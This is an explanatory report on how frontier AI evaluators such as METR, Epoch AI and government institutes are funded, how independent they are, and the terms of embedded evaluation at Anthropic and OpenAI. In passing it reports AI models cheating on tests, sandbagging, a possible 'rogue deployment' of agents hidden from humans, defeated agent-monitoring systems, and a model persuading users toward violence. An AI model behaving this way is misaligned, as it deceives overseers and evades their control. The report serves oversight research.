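OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the figure was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

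A gap of 15 points on a few hundred problems is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The public version of o3 also differed from the one in OpenAI's announcement, so the December score described a model and setup that customers could not buy.

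Epoch AI can use the held-out set to look for an unfair advantage, which is likely if a model solves a much larger share of the 250 problems whose answers its developer knows than of the 50 whose answers the developer doesn't know. The check is rather weak, however. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems and both groups are equally hard, the difference would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A developer could therefore gain an advantage of 5 or 10 points without much risk of discovery.

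Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and its *Funders* page now lists its work for AI companies. OpenAI paid for two further projects in 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data and a verifier for a newer collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. The page gives amounts for most grants but none for company contracts, so readers can't work out how much of Epoch AI's income comes from AI companies. Epoch AI also discloses there that it holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

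Most of Epoch AI's disclosed funding comes from donors. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. With that income, Epoch AI can turn down commissions whose terms it dislikes much more easily than if it depended on each new contract.

The newer collection, whose pilot Schmidt Sciences paid for, also reduces the problem of access. No mathematician has solved its questions, so there are no answers to hand over to a funder. This suits mathematics, where people can often check an answer they could not find themselves. It is hard to see how it would work for an alignment test, where the right conduct is usually obvious and the tester wants to know whether the model will behave that way.

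### Sharing results to avoid paying twice

Several organisations may pay to run the same test on the same model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay for overlapping runs because none of them can see the others' records. If all four ran PaperBench on one model at $9,500 per run, they would spend $38,000 in total. If they shared the record of a single run, they could save $28,500 or spend it on tests that nobody has run.

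Anyone who uses a score later also needs to know which model, instructions and settings produced it, and often what the model did on each task. EvalEval, a research coalition that Hugging Face hosts with the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, has built a common format for such records called Every Eval Ever. It includes programs that convert records from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Each record also includes whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test.

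Evaluation Cards, a project of the same coalition, makes these records easier to read. It combines them with information about the models and benchmarks, and flags scores that readers can't fairly compare, as well as missing settings. It also sorts out names, since different sources may call the same model "gpt-4" or "OpenAI GPT-4". In another example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 reported for the MATH benchmark covers only the advanced problems in a 500-question version.

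Records of benchmark results are still incomplete. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, only about a tenth of the recommended documentation was available. A shared library of incomplete records would save little money, because a careful user would have to rerun the tests.

The size of the possible saving is also uncertain. The Hugging Face survey claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That would halve the cost, but Ndzomga's method of selecting tasks saves about as much or more on agent tests. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks in which agents train models, because nobody has found a reliable way to shorten those.

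No one has shown how often people pay twice for the same evaluation. Published duplicates seem to be rare, since nearly every score that Reuel and colleagues collected came from only one party. Unpublished duplicates may be common, since companies and auditors keep many results private, but these organisations are the least likely to share the records needed to check.

Some duplication is also worth paying for. If the developer ran the test, an outsider who reuses its record saves money but doesn't learn whether the developer ran it properly. As a reasonable compromise, the outsider can repeat a random sample of the tasks and reuse the rest if the results agree. Someone still has to pay for the first run, and a shared library gives everyone another reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

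### Is alignment testing worse funded?

Much of the software serves both capability and alignment tests. A harness such as Inspect can run a programming exam or a scenario in which an agent finds a colleague's password. Alignment tests also need tools that capability tests often don't, such as an auditor model to play the other people in a scenario, a judge whose verdicts people have checked, and ways to stop the tested model from recognising the test.

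The largest known grants and investments have gone to measuring capability. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a project by METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. Epoch AI's large grants and LMArena's $250 million from investors also mostly support comparisons of what models can do. Publicly recorded funding for alignment tools is much smaller, and there is no recorded sum for Petri.

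This suggests that alignment tools are worse funded, but nobody has published a full count. Anthropic and AISI pay staff to build alignment tests but don't report the cost separately. Some of the money for capability tests also helps with alignment. For example, METR's capability tests revealed how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Commercial demand probably widens the difference. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all paid Epoch AI for benchmarks or evaluations, and a good score in mathematics helps a developer sell its model. A developer gains less from paying for a public test of how often its agents exceed their instructions, especially if it expects rivals to do better.

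## Foundations and governments as funders of outside evaluators

Developers have a commercial reason to pay for capability tests, so outside work on alignment probably relies more on foundations and governments. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), the broadest count of who does outside testing, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, about two per system card.

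The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. A few names would recur even if every evaluator drew its funders at random from one list, but the study found the funding significantly more concentrated than that. Evaluators that share a funder can lose income at the same time if the funder changes its priorities, and a second opinion is worth less when both evaluators worry about the same donor.

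The 68% is a share of citations, not of effort or money. A short automated test counts the same as an investigation that takes several people two weeks. Developers also write the system cards, so the count excludes outside tests that no developer chose to cite.

The study can map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained nothing about how the testers were paid. These gaps can make funding look more or less concentrated than it is. Suppose six of ten evaluators name the same foundation as a donor and the other four name nobody. Funding is more concentrated than it looks if those four also depend on that foundation's grants, and less concentrated if each has a different donor. If a developer secretly pays one of them, that evaluator looks more independent than it is.

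### METR's donors

METR is the main example of an evaluator funded mostly by donations. Its first large sum came in 2024 from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR now also lists among its funders foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds, and the British government's AISI, which also tests AI models itself. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

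On 14 August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, about four times its share of the Audacious money. The announcement does not break the sum down by donor, and METR's list of supporters omits amounts. The amounts matter for independence because an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one of its ten donors has good reason to keep that donor happy, whereas losing one of ten equal donors would reduce its income by only a tenth.

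The list is also open-ended, ending with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to known only to a small internal group, which METR applies to subjects including funding and relationships with AI companies. The policy doesn't show that METR has secret donors, but outsiders can't rule them out from the public list.

METR does not accept money from AI companies and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' own risk reports or its tests of new models. Its rule on individual donors has become stricter. In an earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier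 AI company, according to its *Why donate?* page.

Companies still give METR free model usage, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could probably afford to buy much of this. In the yearly budget worked out above, repeated runs for 20 releases cost about $0.7 million, or 1% of what METR raised in six months, although its staff's everyday use of AI would add to the bill. Paying for its own usage would end an awkward gift, but not METR's more serious dependence on companies for unreleased models and internal records, which it cannot buy on the open market.

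Donations have paid for work that no single developer was likely to commission. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

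METR based its judgement of alignment mainly on real incidents, cheating in its own tests and information about how companies trained their models. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations. METR is one of the best-placed evaluators, so its choice is a reason to doubt the value of the usual alignment benchmarks. A donor might reasonably conclude that funding incident records and access would be more informative than funding another set of scenarios.

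METR's main constraint has also changed. In an earlier appeal, METR said that fundraising partly limited its recruitment because AI companies were raising their pay so fast. One reader replied that METR did great work but might not be the best choice for individual donors. Many foundations can give only or mainly to charities, so individuals free to support other kinds of organisation may find ones that need the money more. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has since told Business Insider that the problem is talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If all 35 earned that much, their pay would total $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover it for four years.

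### Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals

While METR raises money for a whole organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has also paid for individual tests. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and governments later used several of those it funded. It cites three examples: LAB-Bench for biology research, Cybench for hacking, and METR's own tasks. The British and American institutes used all three, at government expense, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

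The second call, which closed in April 2025, covered three areas. The first was harder benchmarks, because some existing ones were becoming too easy for models. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had matched or passed people in two of five LAB-Bench categories. The second was the science of evaluation, such as how much better tools improve a model's score, and whether a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without anyone noticing. The third was outside access to models under tighter security. Companies could apply, but faced a higher bar than non-profits.

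Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that could show when a model is dangerous as well as when it is not. A model that fails an easy hacking test is probably not capable of dangerous hacking, but passing proves little. A test that can show a model is dangerous has to include the hardest steps of a real attack, so it costs more to write and takes longer to run. Open Philanthropy also preferred tasks that mirror professional work and give partial credit, and it encouraged applicants to use AISI's free Inspect software.

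Open Philanthropy's call mostly asked for tests of capability. The closest it came to alignment was asking for tests of skills that could undermine human oversight, such as scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its own situation. But testing whether a model can deceive its supervisors doesn't measure how often it does so in ordinary work. It also expected a typical grant to last between six months and two years, while a benchmark needs repair for as long as people use it.

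### The dispute over METR's independence

The amount METR has raised has drawn attention to its sources. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't cover investors.

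Some of METR's named supporters have links to people who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round. These investors may no longer hold their stakes.

In the most widely read version of the charge, the writer Kevin Bass argued in September 2026 that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR therefore gives Anthropic favorable reviews. Each step in this argument needs separate evidence. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it.

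Moskovitz confirms the shareholding but says that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The foundation therefore still has a financial interest, since a 1% fall in the value of such a stake would cost it $77 million, more than METR raised in six months.

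The evidence is weaker for the second step, from Moskovitz's money to METR. METR's list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. However, Open Philanthropy cited METR's tasks as an example of benchmarks funded through its 2023 call. This implies that at least some of its money reached that work, though Open Philanthropy did not say how much.

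Personal ties also link funders, evaluators and AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's staff are active in, or close to, organisations that benefit from its grants. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When she left OpenAI, she signed a non-disparagement agreement, which she now thinks is unlikely to be enforceable. She later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. If METR can't remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the reports the conflict affects.

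Nobody has documented that any of this changed a finding. The best check would be to compare METR's results for Anthropic with its results for rivals, or with another evaluator's results for the same model. The public record allows only a rough comparison. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, which is mild evidence against favouritism.

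METR writes about Anthropic more often than about OpenAI. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, its updates page listed seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, and three of OpenAI's. A critic could take this as a sign of closeness, but it could equally mean that Anthropic gives METR access more readily. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. Either way, an evaluator that relies on invitations will know most about the companies that invite it.

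METR's freedom to publish bad news had a partial test in November 2026, when it reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who previously worked at Open Philanthropy and has a social tie to Anthropic's circle, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, an unwelcome conclusion for the company. But the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the trend. METR disclosed that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

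An alarming report doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent, because developers can use alarming results as publicity. Leicht warns that when they do, evaluators come under suspicion of collaborating with them. Findings with no sales value, such as the discovery that a tester could switch off a monitoring system, are better evidence of independence.

In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on what makes an evaluator "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, it should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. METR meets these conditions by its own account. The conditions as reported do not mention donors who hold shares in the companies, and applying a rule that did would require donation amounts, which METR doesn't publish.

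### What government institutes can pay for and demand

Governments, unlike foundations, can give evaluators a legal right to examine a model, but the British and American institutes began without one. Britain's AISI, part of a government department, tests unreleased models when developers agree. CAISI, its American counterpart within NIST, also began with voluntary agreements. Because they are publicly funded, neither institute needs developers' money, but both, like METR, have reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

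The two institutes started with very different budgets. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. METR raised about seven times that amount from donors in six months of 2026. The institutes' opening budgets are a poor guide to their current spending. Government funding also doesn't guarantee money for every task, as Arcadia Impact found when it asked AISI to pay for more staff on Inspect Evals.

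The European Union has the most extensive legal powers to evaluate models. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can appoint independent experts to do this work. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. In 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff at the AI Office, but only some of them would test models, because the office also promotes the use of AI and coordinates national authorities.

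Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued before the August deadline that the AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce the safety standards, and proposed to fill part of the gap with donations. One grant, of $500,000, was for FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to develop evaluations for a consortium that serves the AI Office. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests of manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Another grant, of $200,000, was for Apart Research to run a six-month task force on manipulation tests.

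Founders Pledge was raising money for these grants, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Still, if its account is accurate, private donors are paying for part of a public regulator's work. This may get the tests built quickly, but it also makes the regulator's ability to enforce the law depend on donors who can stop giving and who don't answer to voters for what they fund.

Public money also depends on politics. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from subjects such as bias towards crime and national security. In June the US government renamed its own institute and gave it a stronger mission to help American companies. The United States had helped to lead the first joint test by the international network of government institutes, in November 2024, but took no part in the third, in July 2025. The change of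 mission may not have caused the absence, but it shows that a country can leave a shared programme within a year. A government that wants AI companies to invest at home may also be slow to publish a finding that could drive one away, even if the law allows publication.

### Who controls a shared test

Joint testing should help governments with small budgets because several countries can contribute to one evaluation, though this doesn't determine how much control each country gets. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa from 2022 to 2025. It also examined the role each of ten members played in the network's three published joint tests.

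Their PAAI framework has four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and access to models. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, adequacy covers whether they are good enough for the purpose, and independence covers whether the evaluator can choose, run, publish and repeat a test without somebody else's approval. Three researchers classified each project separately and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

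In three of the twelve projects, African researchers led the design but ran their tests using computing or model access that others controlled. Adan and colleagues rated all three as partly independent. They rated only two projects as highly independent, the same two that had African control of both design and infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, leading the design was never enough by itself for a high rating in these cases. Twelve well-documented projects are too few to show how common each arrangement is.

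The two highly independent projects were inexpensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation and used about 20 hours of GPU time for one of its studies, which would cost well under $100 at ordinary rental prices. SAfriSenti, a South African project, had no outside funding and used university hardware and some rented computing, though its reliance on volunteers to label data limited its size. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans also needed only one consumer-grade GPU, but the hospitals in five African countries that supplied the scans had no documented part in the design or analysis, and buying them a GPU would not have changed that.

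Kenya's part in the joint tests shows the same division between governments. In February 2025 its institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the labelling guide. By July Kenya had a larger role, building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that exercise. The lead supplied the scoring tools and, according to the reports, ran Kenya's tasks. Of the four other members that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

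National wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. Like Kenya, Canada has no record of running a model in any of the three exercises, while Australia ran its own tests in two. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or preferred other work. The division was risky because automatic scoring in the July exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice such errors had little control over the tools, and no Indian institute took part.

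Adan and colleagues conclude that short-term funding can produce a good study but cannot support checks on each new version of a model for years, a lesson that applies well beyond Africa. All twelve projects they examined relied on resources with an end date. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, combined five short-term sources, each with its own application. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Adan and colleagues propose funding institutions for several years, with their own computing resources and the authority to choose what they test.

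They also count a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but they say free usage from a company gives only partial control. By that rule, METR has only partial control of what it needs despite its $71 million in commitments, because the developers can withdraw the models.

### How large is the shortfall?

The cost of outside evaluation depends mainly on what evaluators are supposed to do. The table gives three versions of the job and what each would cost.

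| Work covered | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests every major release from five developers | $8.7 million | The yearly budget worked out above |
| Four evaluators each have the budget METR wanted for 2026 | $60 million | METR's stated need of $15 million, times four |
| Outside evaluators work inside one developer | At least $400 million | Plans of Anthropic and Accenture |

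Existing donations could pay for the first version. The $71 million METR raised in six months would provide almost $24 million a year for three years, well above the roughly $15 million METR told donors it could use in 2026. Spread over five years, it would provide $14.2 million a year, slightly less than that amount. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an "annualized" $142 million, but that assumes METR will raise as much again every six months and spend it within the year.

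The second version assumes that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, the three specialised private evaluators that Brundage and colleagues name alongside METR, each need as much money as METR. With METR's share covered, the other three would need $45 million a year between them. Their shortfall is at most that amount, since they already have some income and several do narrower work. A fair estimate of the shortfall for the present kind of testing is therefore between zero and $45 million a year, with the true figure probably in the lower half of that range.

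The third version is a much larger job. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation inside Anthropic, though good evaluation may need more or less than that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine security, governance and safeguards as well as models, at every frontier developer. Nobody has published a cost for that. If the cost per developer were close to what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend, existing donations would cover very little of it.

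Some of the clearest unmet needs are small and come from organisations less prominent than METR: upkeep of shared software, computing for Kenya's institute, and tests for the EU's AI Office. The timing of funding can be as much of a problem as the total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post by itbb based on tax filings, puts Redwood Research's revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, so the drop may look worse than it was. But Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for a little over two years at that rate. An organisation in that position will hesitate to hire people for a three-year project.

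Evaluators' budgets are often compared with AI companies' spending or valuations, which helps show how much the industry could afford to pay but not how much evaluators need. METR's $71 million is about 0.007% of Anthropic's valuation, and the percentage would still be tiny if METR had all the money it could use. Most of a developer's spending can go on chips and data centres, and an evaluator needs few additional tests when a developer doubles its computing to serve twice as many customers with the same model. Putting that model into a new scaffold costs the developer almost nothing, but the evaluator may have to repeat the whole set of tests. To work out how much evaluators need, somebody has to count the releases and the settings in which people use them, decide which failure rates are worth ruling out, and then find enough people to do the work.

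## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and talk to staff directly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. By late November, Anthropic had brought in Accenture and METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

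In every such arrangement, someone has to choose the evaluator, agree on a contract, pay for the work, give access to systems and records, review the draft report, publish it, and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. In the 2026 arrangements, the company has the final say over which evaluator to choose and whether to invite it back, and evaluators have had to bargain over the other steps.

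### Choosing the evaluator and the questions

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, which has about 799,000 staff. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and has tested models for other leading developers, according to Accenture. The partnership covers alignment assessments, tests of safeguards and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks.

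Accenture also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A finding that put businesses off Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales. The open letter on independent evaluators, published the same day as the evaluation deal, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with AI developers, a condition Accenture fails on any ordinary reading.

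Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well be useful, but it is closer to the extra expertise that the Frontier Model Forum describes than to an inspection.

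A company can influence the result by choosing people as well as organisations. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company could use this power to exclude someone who might take secrets to a rival, or someone with a record of harsh reports.

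The contract then determines which questions the evaluator may investigate. Apollo will examine four agreed claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as tests that confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence on them. An evaluator with such a contract may find that a claim is false, but has less opportunity to discover problems outside those claims.

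METR's contract with OpenAI gives it more freedom, but within a narrow area. Its alignment assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and decide what to look for. It proposed a wider scope in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR can't follow a problem into another run unless OpenAI agrees.

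Transluce's task is instead to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. This could reveal some of the choices discussed earlier, such as how hard a developer looks for bad behaviour.

### Who pays, and how much

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, in a policy framework mentioned in The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

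Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion over five years, and this money is not Accenture's fee. Anthropic says it will build capacity "in this area", meaning evaluation. Accenture says it will go to "AI safety", which could include services for its other clients, so the combined $400 million a year may overstate what evaluation inside Anthropic will cost. Accenture can easily afford its $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of its $70 billion revenue. Anthropic's annual share alone would pay about 570 researchers at the midpoint of the salary range METR advertised in 2026, or roughly 16 times METR's whole staff.

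METR's recent work at Anthropic needed far fewer people. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At the same midpoint salary, those eleven weeks cost about $185,000. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

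That assessment began before Amodei's pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, describing the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators. In September METR was also negotiating with Anthropic to join the embedded programme at its own expense. It later emerged that six METR researchers had access close to an employee's.

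Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years of work, which would cost about $700,000 at METR's pay. OpenAI will supply tools and computing, but neither Mother Jones nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions who pays the salaries at Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments.

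| Company | Evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | Staff and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic | Unclear; investment planned over five years |
| Anthropic | METR, study of research speed | METR | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Anthropic | METR, embedded programme | METR, under the plan of September | Six researchers; duration unclear |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Unclear | Six staff for four months |
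| OpenAI | METR | METR, under its own policy | Two assessments; staff unclear |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Unclear | Unclear |

Based on these figures, donors could probably afford a good deal of embedded evaluation. Keeping six people at each of five developers all year would cost about $10.5 million in salaries at the midpoint of METR's pay range, less than the $15 million METR told donors it could use in 2026. Benefits, computing, security and management would add to that, and a team of six could not cover everything Accenture is supposed to do.

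### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", but when it announced the Accenture deal, it acknowledged that many details were still open and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's eleven-week study better shows what access Anthropic gives in practice. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff, saw internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and read a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August.

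OpenAI's terms are known in more detail and, on paper, give evaluators broad technical access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each evaluator gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task. Apollo's access is limited to agreed models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

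Access to people is much narrower. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses whom to authorise. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer can't quietly report a fault to them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because staff can point out things the evaluators have missed.

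These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Apollo's staff can't freely ask someone on another team what went wrong last week, or learn from internal messages which questions to ask, as an ordinary employee can. The phrase never meant access to everything, since a large company restricts what its own employees can see.

OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved. Tomek Korbak was not persuaded. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

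Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion on 28 November, although he welcomed the programme and considered the partners credible. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He hopes OpenAI will follow the first phase with fuller access.

The companies have reason to be cautious, since a person who has worked inside one developer could take valuable knowledge to another. Reuters reported in October that the negotiations covered having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may speak less openly if a colleague from management is in the room. A ban on working in two places would require METR, which had about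 35 employees at last count, to keep separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and would make it harder for anyone to compare the two companies.

### Who controls the report

The company reads an embedded evaluator's drafts before publication. It needs to check for trade secrets and security risks, but readers may need some of the same information to judge the danger. For instance, a description of how the company trains a model could help a rival and also reveal why the model learned to deceive.

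Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in talks with some evaluators.

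Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. The right to approve reports lets Anthropic block them, so if it treats Faculty as a new firm, it will be able to block reports by an evaluator it pays.

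OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This is better for readers than a right of approval, because the report still appears and they know that something is missing. But the company still decides what counts as confidential, and a contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

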